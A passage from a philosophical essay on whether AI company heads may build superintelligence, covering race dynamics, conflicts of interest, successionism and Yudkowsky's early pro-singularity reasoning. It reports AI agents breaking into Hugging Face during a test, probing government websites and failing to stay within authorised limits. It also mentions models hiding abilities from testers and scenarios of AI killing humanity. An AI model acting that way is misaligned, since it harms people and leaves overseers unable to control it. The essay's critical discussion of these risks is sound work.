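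The second premise is the best supported, since the company heads have said it themselves. They dispute how much weight the danger deserves. Amodei criticises predictions of doom derived from first principles, and says that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong. He accepts that there is a risk and thinks his company can reduce it.

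Much more depends on the third premise, which is about what these people would do if they wanted nothing for themselves. Nobody can observe that, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who decides for all humanity whether to develop AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the extinction risk, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if nobody could bring that risk down to zero. This result reverses only if extra wealth can keep increasing people's welfare without limit, because the gains from success can then outweigh the loss of everything.

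Even if an unselfish planner would refrain, going ahead may not show that Altman has a selfish motive. The planner controls the whole world and can stop everyone, whereas Altman can only stop OpenAI. An unselfish person in his position might reasonably go ahead if he thought that other companies would carry on.

### Four other explanations

Häggström thinks that what the companies are doing is morally impermissible, but he does not explain it mainly by the heads' wish to live longer. He offers four explanations and believes that all of them contribute:

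- If one company doesn't build superintelligence, another will.
- Each company thinks that humanity is better off if it gets there before the others.
- Company cultures encourage a macho confidence that "we can handle it".
- The market rewards speed in the short term.

Altman gave an example of the first in 2019, when he said that "technology happens because it is possible". If that is true, refusing to build a technology only changes who builds it, as Vinge argued about countries. But anyone who uses this defense must also give up much of the credit. If superintelligence will arrive with or without OpenAI, so will the cures it brings, and Altman cannot count the lives they save among his reasons for going ahead.

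The claim is also only about whether it will arrive, and a company can still affect how soon it does. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence forever but wants it delayed until 2040 so that the world can prepare. A company that speeds up the race makes such a delay harder, even if others would be racing anyway.

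Häggström compares companies that act on the first and fourth explanations to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much the heads want to win, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two companies can each race or hold back. The extinction risk is 2% if both hold back, 10% if one races, and 15% if both race. Each head values surviving at 100 and extinction at 0. Winning the race alone adds a prize to the value of surviving, and losing subtracts the same amount. With a prize of 10, a head who races alone can expect 0.90 × 110 = 99.

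| | Prize of 10: hold back | Prize of 10: race | Prize of 8: hold back | Prize of 8: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 98 | 99 | 98 | 97.2 |
| Rival races | 81 | 85 | 82.8 | 85 |

With a prize of 10, each head does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both race and both end up with 85 instead of 98. Each head's wish to win keeps the race going, as the motive objection claims. With a prize of 8, racing is better only if the rival races, so a head who was sure the rival would hold back would hold back too. Here the race continues because neither can trust the other, and a treaty with inspections could solve that problem. The heads look equally reckless in both cases while they are racing, but how they respond to an offer to stop would show which case they are in.

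The second explanation fits the history of the companies well. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind. One of them, Musk, had fallen out with Larry Page of Google, DeepMind's owner, over whether machines may replace people. The founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. Even if each founder was sincere, they can't all be right that the world is safest if their own company wins, and every new company joined the race without removing an old one. xAI, which started late, raised $10 billion in July 2025 alone to catch up, according to TIME (2025). A founder who argues "better us than them" has to show that his company replaces a more dangerous one or makes the others behave better. Anthropic's defenders could say that its safety policies led rivals to adopt similar ones, which is plausible but hard to measure.

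If the third explanation is correct and the heads sincerely believe that they can cope, their fault is closer to negligence than to selfishness. The third premise of the motive objection then fails for them, because they would go ahead even if they wanted nothing for themselves. Market pressure has a more mixed effect, since a head who races because investors demand it may want the money himself or may want only to keep his company alive. As Häggström stresses, explaining this behaviour does not excuse it. But the motive objection is about why these people act, and on the present evidence, their personal wishes are one cause among several.

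### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Critics can fairly say that a promise to be careful is worth little if it lapses as soon as rivals catch up. One would expect this change from either head in the table, since both race when the rival does.

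Both leading companies paused some of their work in the summer. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, and the Associated Press connected this pause with agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

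These pauses probably hurt the companies a good deal, and a head who cared only about winning would have tried harder to avoid them. But most came after something had gone wrong in public, when carrying on might have hurt the companies even more through lawsuits and regulation. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The shelved model is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before release.

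On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

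This is close to the test the table suggests, because somebody offered to slow down and rivals had to answer. Altman's and Musk's answers count against the view that they would race whatever anyone else did. But they gave up little by agreeing. Letting evaluators in does not slow a company unless it has to act on what they find. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. A company giving up a lead under an agreement its rivals were keeping would be stronger evidence.

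### Whether the motive matters

If the critics could prove that one of these company heads acts only from a wish to live forever, John Stuart Mill would have said that this does not show he acts wrongly. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that someone who saves a drowning person acts rightly whether he does it from duty or in the hope of payment, and that the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer. A critic raised the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant *intends* something different from an ordinary rescuer, since the rescue is only the first step of a worse act.

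The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reached a similar view by another route in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Someone deciding whether he may do something looks at the facts that count for and against it, and these don't usually include his own motives. His motives matter mainly to what the act means to the people it affects, and therefore to whether they should blame him. Scanlon allowed exceptions, such as an insincere expression of concern, which can wrong the person who relies on it.

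Häggström's paper opens with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. His wish to get home for dinner has no bearing on whether he may do it. If a passenger were bleeding to death, the passenger's need might justify the jump even if the driver were thinking only of his dinner. And a driver who sincerely wanted to help his passengers would still have no right to risk their lives to save them five minutes.

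The fourth premise of the motive objection therefore looks false as it stands. Whether the head of an AI company may build superintelligence depends on whether the possible benefits justify the danger, not on whether the head is selfish. The objection to risk imposition remains, and it applies to Amodei and Musk alike. A selfish motive would still help to predict what a head will do. If making superintelligence safe took another fifty years, a head who mainly wanted to live to see it would be strongly tempted to build it sooner.

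### Conflict of interest

A stronger form of the charge is that the people who stand to gain from building superintelligence also estimate how dangerous it is and decide whether to go ahead. This is a conflict of interest even if none of them is selfish. A judge who owns shares in a company likewise must not hear its case, however honest she is. Häggström worries that ambition may bias Amodei's reasoning, and says that high intelligence does not reliably protect people against such bias.

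The companies' own safety tests illustrate the conflict. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, said more research was needed, and released the model. Under the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI tested its models in four dangerous areas and set both the thresholds and the rules for what it would do if a model crossed them. Häggström argues that such tests fail even when the testers are honest, because they can't cover every situation a model will meet, a clever model may hide its abilities, and a model that is good at manipulation could manipulate its testers. He goes too far in calling strict reliance on them useless, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But when the results are unclear, someone who works for the company has to judge them.

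Amodei's appeal to experience makes the problem harder. He may well be right that people who build AI every day understand it better than outsiders do, but then the best-informed estimates tend to come from the people with the most to gain. He could lessen the problem by publishing his detailed reasons for confidence, which Häggström says he owes everyone.

Even if every company were honest, letting each decide alone would make the release of a dangerous system more likely. Suppose five companies could each release such a system, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse", because the most optimistic party decides for everyone. People who think the danger is very high also tend not to found AI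 companies, so the founders are likely to be more optimistic than other equally informed people.

A conflict of interest does not show that the companies' estimates are wrong. Their heads have named alarming figures, which they would have hidden if they only wanted to reassure customers. Critics have interests too, such as selling books or defending a reputation for foresight. But a critic who overestimates the danger can at most delay a benefit, unless he persuades people to give it up for good, while a company head who underestimates the danger may get everyone killed. The charge therefore gives the rest of us good reason not to let the companies judge the risk alone, and to want outside evaluators who can stop a project as well as watch it, though it does not settle whether anyone may build superintelligence.

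Politicians have begun to make the same argument. Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California in 2026, says in The Nation's *Tom Steyer Is Prepared to Take On the AI Billionaires* that those who will profit most from AI should not write the rules for it. But handing the decision to governments would not remove the conflict of interest. Walters (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, that the Californian politicians trying to get tougher on AI also depend on proceeds from AI stocks for the state budget.

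## Hugo de Garis and the view that machines may replace humanity

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis was prepared to risk everyone's survival for the sake of machines he did not expect to live to see, whereas Zoltan Istvan puts his own survival first. De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and spent decades trying to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. He first described the moral dilemma raised by this work in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) and developed it in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published under that title in 2005. His position is an early form of *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity.

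### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine of godlike intelligence. In a 2008 summary, also called *The Artilect War*, he estimates its processing speed and the brain's. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that carry up to 10 bits a second, so it processes roughly 10¹⁶ bits a second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. De Garis expected storage of that density by about 2020, but nobody has built such a device.

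De Garis predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects. Those in favour, the "Cosmists", will see building them as the destiny of the species and as something close to a religion. They will accept the risk that artilects might come to regard people as pests and exterminate them, because to Cosmists one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. The "Terrans" will answer that the risk is zero only if nobody builds an artilect. De Garis also describes "Cyborgs", who, much like Kurzweil, hope to avoid the conflict by becoming artilects themselves. He thinks this is naïve, since people would not all change at the same rate. In his view, a mother who added a grain of artilect matter to her baby's brain would have killed the baby and replaced it with an alien.

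De Garis argues that the Terrans will have to strike before the artilects are too powerful to stop, and that the Cosmists will foresee this and arm themselves. He expects the war to come late this century and to kill billions. He extrapolates that figure from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (about a million), the First World War (about 20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three wars are too few to establish a reliable trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Opponents of artilects also wouldn't have to kill anyone, since a government could ban the work and imprison people who continued it.

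De Garis calls himself publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He wrote the book to raise the alarm, and he thinks humanity should have the choice of stopping the Cosmists before they get too far. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he is horrified that people might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". But he kept building artificial brains, because he thought the dangerous stage was decades away and the machines would be useful until then.

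De Garis explains his private loyalty with a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago, when its only inhabitants are bacteria. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger, and there will never be an Einstein or a Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy. He thinks that if it is, it would also be a tragedy for humans to block whatever artilects would create, even though the larger creatures that did evolve went on to eat bacteria in enormous numbers.

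Most people will agree with de Garis about Beethoven, but bacteria feel nothing and have no plans, so nobody had to weigh their interests against his. Bacteria also still flourish, many of them inside us, so the story better supports letting something greater arise alongside us than letting it replace us. De Garis adds that humans are too stupid to recognise the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth. If so, we are being asked to risk our lives for something whose value we cannot judge.

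### How far the present holders go

Google co-founder Larry Page is the most powerful person said to hold such a view, but the evidence is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark heard him argue with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats Tegmark's account, in which Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Page also accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior merely because it is made of silicon. Musk has often told the same story. Tegmark reports that Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free, so by this account Page was not treating extinction as an acceptable loss.

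Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence "or augmented humans" is inevitable, and encouraged people to think positively about it. He sees it as one of the four great stages of the universe, after dust became stars and planets gave rise to life. He acknowledged that some successions would be bad, and agreed that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that humans should not resist their rise. Sutton thus accepts that humans will lose their dominance, but the views described here do not require anyone to die.

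Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who interviews researchers about what should follow humanity, goes further. He holds that advanced AI should have the moral aim of creating a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself" in humanity's place. He organised a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in 2025, which the Center for Genetics and Society describes in an excerpt from Wired. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a later one, at which the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could simply be a tool for people. Faggella does not welcome every succession, and he discussed which ones to avoid with the writer Robert Wright (2026). Commenting on *My podcast with Dan Faggella* (Aaronson), a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he hoped that some fundamental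 moral truth might ensure human wellbeing even under a worthy successor, but said he was "not wildly optimistic".

Milder ideas have similar names. In an interview that Faggella titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a whole civilisation that AI has helped to become wiser. The research group Forethought discusses the case for a "handoff", in which people let AI systems make important decisions because the systems would make them much better. People could hand over decisions and go on living, just as a patient can let a doctor choose a treatment, though a patient can usually change doctors.

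Jaron Lanier, who called belief in the singularity a religion, thinks that few people want humans to get out of the way, but that those who do hold very influential positions, Futurism reports. People with this view also differ from most people who argue about extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of that debate, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Better forecasts might eventually settle their dispute, but not one with a Cosmist, who can accept Yampolskiy's forecast and still want to build the machine.

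### Whether greater minds have greater value

De Garis argues mainly that artilects would matter more than people because their minds would be so much greater. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers how three theories of moral standing would treat a superhuman mind. If a life matters because of its pleasures and pains, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might count for vastly more. If it matters because of rational capacities, a far more rational machine might also count for more, although Kant, the best-known defender of that theory, did not rank people this way. The third theory bases moral standing on the capacity to flourish, for instance in friendship, and it is less obvious that a faster mind would have more of that capacity.

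None of these theories bases moral standing on processing speed. De Garis claims that an artilect is worth a trillion trillion people, the same number he gives for how many times faster it would run, which suggests that he treated speed as a measure of value. But he also says that the best supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's processing rate and far from intelligent. If speed determined moral value, switching one off would have been nearly as bad as killing a person.

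His argument also depends almost entirely on the number. If one artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, and 8 billion people are alive, a one in 125 trillion chance of creating a single artilect would balance the certain death of everyone. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt either the number or the assumption that it is right to kill people whenever something more valuable will replace them. The assumption is doubtful even when only humans are involved. A surgeon may not kill a dull patient and use his organs to save one genius, or even five.

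Nobody knows whether artilects would be conscious. If they had no experiences, a galaxy full of them might contain nothing of value on the first theory, and perhaps on the others too. The title of Faggella's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the condition for giving way. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* adds that successors should be distinct individuals, and asks whether they would have art and curiosity.

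A clever machine could easily pass for conscious. Hansen and Olesen, in *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, point out that scientists have identified the signs of sentience in living things, and that some of those signs help the organism maintain itself. For example, an animal that guards its wounded leg is protecting something it needs. The same sign may be much weaker evidence of sentience when an engineer reproduces it in a machine that doesn't maintain itself. The problem is worse for systems trained on human writing, since they can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any.

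A Cosmist can respond to this doubt by giving artilects less weight. If there is a 10% chance that they would be conscious, each is still worth a tenth of a trillion trillion people. But he has a strong reason to wait. If their civilisation could last a billion years, taking a century to find out whether they would be conscious would use a ten-millionth of that time, while replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would be a mistake nobody could correct. De Garis might reply that the Terrans would use the century to ban artilects for good. That may be true, but it is a reason to persuade the Terrans, and waiting would give him time to do so.

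The doubt about consciousness also partly supports Sutton's point about slavery. If machines can suffer, it would be wrong to build millions of them to serve us without caring how they fare. The remedy is to treat them well or not to build them. When countries abolished slavery, justice required slaveholders to free their slaves, but it did not require everyone else to give up their place to those who were freed.

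### Machines as children

Sutton told Patel that we can choose to call the machines our offspring and be proud of their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, hold strange values and run the world without them, and he suggests that we can accept the same from machines we designed.

Patel replied that kinship is no guarantee, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He thought people should treat AI as good parents treat a child: they should instil honesty and a refusal to do harm, but not plan its whole career. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop us from giving our children a good education.

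Comparing the machines to children also fails in a more basic way. Parents make room for their children because the parents are going to die anyway, and the children don't normally kill them. A child also grows up slowly among people it depends on, with a body and feelings much like theirs, so its parents can guess fairly well what will matter to it. Most people already hope that their own or other people's children will inherit the world. If one company's machines replace humanity, everyone else's children lose that inheritance. De Garis admits this, writing that "your grandchildren will be wiped out, my grandchildren will be wiped out".

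The comparison works better if the Earth becomes uninhabitable for all carbon-based life, a case that Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine. They suggest that people might then create silicon successors that inherit human-like ways of thinking and behaving. Humanity would be like a dying person without heirs who adopts one, and the new beings would take nothing from anybody. Even in this case, the philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether value could emerge from creating such beings. Whatever the answer, the case does not support creating a successor while humanity is healthy, at the risk that the successor kills it.

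### From inevitable to permissible

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

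Patel accepted all four. They are plausible as a forecast, but the first and last are stronger than history supports. Countries with deep disagreements still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The cleverest people don't usually run countries, although the gap between humans and superintelligence would be much wider than any gap between people. The computer scientist David Duvenaud thinks machines are already beginning to displace humans, but he denies that the outcome is inevitable. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he proposes tracking AI's influence, regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation.

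Even if all four steps are right, they do not show that anyone may bring succession about. Sutton moves from inevitability to approval in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton), where he writes that AI can be seen as the inevitable next step of the universe, and that if so, people should greet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But the fact that everyone will die does not give anyone permission to kill them. Sutton's four steps also leave open when succession happens and whether humans survive it. Builders can still affect the timing, an objection that also applies to Altman's remark that technology happens because it is possible.

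Sutton also can't consistently claim that the change is inevitable and that it should be voluntary. If it is voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, but their refusal has no effect if it is coming whatever they do. He could answer that individuals may refuse to join even if humanity as a whole cannot, much as the Amish live without most modern technology. That would be a decent form of succession, but the Amish depend on the tolerance of a more powerful society, and no one has shown that a superintelligence would tolerate us in the same way. De Garis undermines the claim of inevitability when he writes that building artilects will be inevitable "because we will choose to do it", since this makes the outcome depend on our choice.

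### The charge of speciesism

Page accused Musk of preferring humans merely because they are human. The blog post *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that description. Its author agrees that a theory on which only "biological meat-humans" have value would be hard to defend. He opposes succession because he prefers his own kind, as he prefers his family to similar strangers. He says biology hardwired this preference into him. That may explain the preference, but it does not justify it, since a racist could say the same.

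Bernard Williams gave a better defence of favouring humans in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006. Sutton asks us to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe, but Williams denied that the universe has one. He argued that nothing is important to the cosmos, humans included, which leaves only what matters to us. When someone rescues a stranger "because he's a human being", we understand the reason and do not ask for another. Williams thought that racism works differently, because racists seldom appeal to skin colour alone and usually add false claims about character or intelligence.

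Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study our history and conclude that they must remove us before things in this part of the universe can improve. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning convincing and help them. Williams thought the right question to ask those people was "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the word "speciesism", replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason. A white South African who opposed apartheid was told that he had betrayed his own side, but he was right to do so. Singer seems right about the question. If intelligent, sensitive aliens lived peacefully among us, their not being human would be a bad reason to deny them a hospital bed, and the same would apply to a conscious machine.

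But people can object to replacement without sharing the human prejudice. Suppose a company could breed people twice as clever and twice as happy as the rest of us, with a 10% chance that they would kill everyone else. Going ahead would be wrong, even though the newcomers would be as human as we are. People have a claim not to be killed to make room for someone better, and this claim doesn't depend on their species. Aaronson, for example, condemns "meat chauvinism" in the same conversation in which he resists Faggella.

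Aaronson and Faggella disagreed about whether we could share any values with our successors. Faggella expects their values to be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail, and thinks we should accept that. Aaronson replied that the Golden Rule may be something all thriving civilisations agree on, as they agree that 5 is prime. If it isn't, and our successors' morality will be utterly alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future at all. Such alien values are a serious problem for the idea of a *worthy* successor, because we can only call a successor worthy by some standard we understand, and Faggella doubts that such a standard would apply.

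### Three views of extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes *going extinct*, the process in which people suffer and die, from *being extinct*, the state in which there are no more people. People may find either one bad. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) uses the distinction to compare three views of a scenario in which an AI improves itself into a superintelligence, kills everyone on Earth over a week by means nobody understands, and uses the atoms of their bodies for its own goals. Torres doubts that this will happen and asks only how bad it would be.

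On an *equivalence view*, which Torres broadly holds, killing everyone would be bad only because of the suffering and the 8 billion early deaths. On a *further-loss view*, it would also be bad because of everything that would never exist, such as future people, art and science. Derek Parfit thought this extra loss so large that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. *Pro-extinctionists* think the world would be better without people, because of the suffering in human life or the damage people do to nature, but nearly all of them still condemn the killing.

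The views differ more sharply if the superintelligence harms nobody and instead uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children. Humanity then dies out over about 120 years.

| | The AI kills everyone in a week | The AI persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths alone | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and the lost future may be the worst part | Still very bad |
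| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world without people is better | Very good |

Most successionists hold a further-loss view with an unusually broad idea of who counts as human, although they may seem to belong in the bottom row. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants of at least comparable moral status. If the superintelligence qualifies, it could kill every one of us without causing "human extinction" in that sense. Greaves and MacAskill could still call the killing a horrible catastrophe, as Torres says, but the future they hoped for would not be lost. Someone working to replace *Homo sapiens* can therefore agree that we must avoid human extinction. Torres thinks some such views should be called pro-extinctionist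 and, with Timnit Gebru, has traced them to a wider bundle of ideologies in the AI industry.

A worthy successor can make up for a lost future, but not for the deaths of people who wanted to live. So a successionist who wants to answer the equivalence view has to show that nobody will be killed or forced out. Sutton's voluntary succession might meet that condition, but de Garis's Cosmists do not try to.

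### Why critics still call it a private ideal

In one respect de Garis is the opposite of the people the motive objection describes. He expected to die in his bed before anyone built an artilect, and even said he was glad of it. He would gain no extra years, and his grandchildren would be among the dead. He hopes for the good of the universe rather than his own. He shows some self-regard when he writes that he would be proud to be considered the "father of the artificial brain", but most scientists would like to be remembered. Eliezer Yudkowsky also put the singularity first as a young man, and he too did not do so for his own survival.

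Yet de Garis expects the Terrans to call the Cosmists "supremely selfish", because they would risk the Terrans' lives along with their own. The complaint is sound, although "selfish" is the wrong word for people who want nothing for themselves. Even an unselfish goal may be one that only some people share, and de Garis himself calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion". People are free to believe that artilects would be gods, and to give up their own comfort or even their lives for them, but freedom of religion does not include the right to sacrifice other people.

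Sutton makes the same complaint about the critics. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must evolve as one wants, and that humans should not feel entitled to control it because they were here first. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in Shanghai in which he recommended "decentralized cooperation" instead of a common purpose. People who would forbid artilects are also imposing a choice, but theirs leaves everyone alive, and a later generation could reverse it, unlike the Cosmists' choice. The only beings who would benefit from the Cosmists' choice do not exist and will not miss anything if nobody creates them.

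De Garis used to end his lectures by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe out humanity. He expected about one in ten to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and their vote had no consequences. Even if 60% of all people were in favor, building artilects would also risk the lives of the 40% who were not.

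## Eliezer Yudkowsky's early case for the singularity, and why he gave it up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, is now one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. In his teens, he wanted it as soon as possible. At 17, in a mailing list message titled *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity", which included an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

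In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) says he got the idea from a library book by Vernor Vinge. He read one paragraph about the singularity and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. At first he assumed that the superhuman "Powers" would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. By 1998 he had grown suspicious of this belief because it suited his own wishes so well. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for spare atoms anyway, perhaps just because it was efficient. He said he was ready to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race.

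A year later, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". This view is a form of successionism. He expected the change to come within his readers' lifetimes, and thought each generation of smarter minds might take only months or days to produce the next.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the early argument in 2008, in a blog post called *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reconstructed from memory what he had believed in 1997, and warned that he did not trust the result. The argument runs roughly as follows:

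1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none and all outcomes are equally good.
2. If it has none, nothing anyone does is better or worse, so this possibility cannot count for or against building a superintelligence.
3. So people should choose as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to settle the question in 2,500 years. It is probably too hard for humans, but a superintelligence could answer it.
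5. A superintelligence that discovered what was right would do it.
6. So building one comes first, whatever the danger to humanity.

He also had an answer to the fear that the machine would wipe out humanity. He argued that either this would be the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do, in which case building the machine can't be wrong.

The second step is a claim about expected value. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If life has a meaning, let *B* be the value of building a superintelligence and *N* the value of not building one. If life has no meaning, both choices are worth 0.

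- Building is worth *pB* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pB*.
- Not building is worth *pN* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pN*.

Building is better whenever *B* is greater than *N*, however small *p* is. Someone who is 99% sure that life is meaningless should therefore choose as if it were meaningful. This part of the argument is correct. Someone packing for a trip can likewise ignore the chance that it will be cancelled.

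The rest of Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1998 was weaker. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of the darker outcomes were 0% or 90%. He argued that all earlier generations had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. Some generation would have to choose between the singularity and extinction, and he saw no reason to put the choice off. But a billion years is a great deal to lose, and even a delay of one lifetime would have let the six billion people alive at the time live out their lives.

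He also had a more ordinary reason for hurrying. In the December message *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that AI would end human history "before it gets ugly", giving war with nanotechnological weapons as an example. This argument at least compares one danger with another. If such a war were likely to kill everyone, a fairly risky superintelligence might be the safer choice. But he could be so confident about the comparison only because he assumed that a superintelligence would do the right thing.

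### The case it leaves out

The first step assumes that meaning either holds for every mind in the universe or doesn't exist. It leaves out a third possibility, that things matter because people, or other creatures, care about them. As one reader commented on another of the 2008 posts, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, "Values disconnected from Valuers is a loser." If so, friendship and music would be truly valuable, even though no argument could prove it to a machine that cared about neither. Such a machine could destroy everything of value without any mistake in its reasoning.

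The fifth step is doubtful as well. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it *should* do would necessarily do it. He attacked this assumption in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. If a machine accepts an argument when one of its transistors puts out +3 volts, an engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a device that sets the transistor to −3 volts at that moment, and the second machine would reject the argument. Whether an argument compels a mind therefore depends on how the mind works. Even if life has an objective purpose, a superintelligence might understand it perfectly and pursue something else.

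| | People build a superintelligence without making sure that it cares about them | People hold off |
|---|---|---|
| Life has a purpose that any superintelligence would follow | The machine serves the purpose, whether or not humanity survives | People may never find the purpose |
| Life has a purpose that a superintelligence could ignore | The machine may defeat the purpose | People can keep looking for it |
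| Nothing matters | No better or worse | No better or worse |
| Things matter because people care about them | The machine may destroy everything valuable | What people value survives, unless something else destroys it |

The early argument covers only two cases, one where there is a purpose that any superintelligence would follow and one where nothing matters. When other cases are included, the danger affects the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a purpose, a 30% chance that things matter because people care about them, and a 60% chance that nothing matters. Suppose also that building a superintelligence gains 100 in the first case and loses 100 in the second, because the machine is indifferent to what people care about. Compared with holding off, building is worth (0.1 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = −20. The 60% chance that nothing matters still makes no difference, as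 Yudkowsky said, but building is now worse than holding off.

A machine could be rational in the sense that matters to engineers, with accurate beliefs and excellent plans, and still want only to make paperclips. A defender of the early argument might reply that researchers want to build rational minds rather than just any possible mind, and that perhaps a fully rational mind would be moved by moral reasons, as Kant believed. But philosophers have argued for centuries about whether reason alone can move anyone to act well, and acting on the early argument would risk everyone's life on the answer being yes.

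### How he changed his mind

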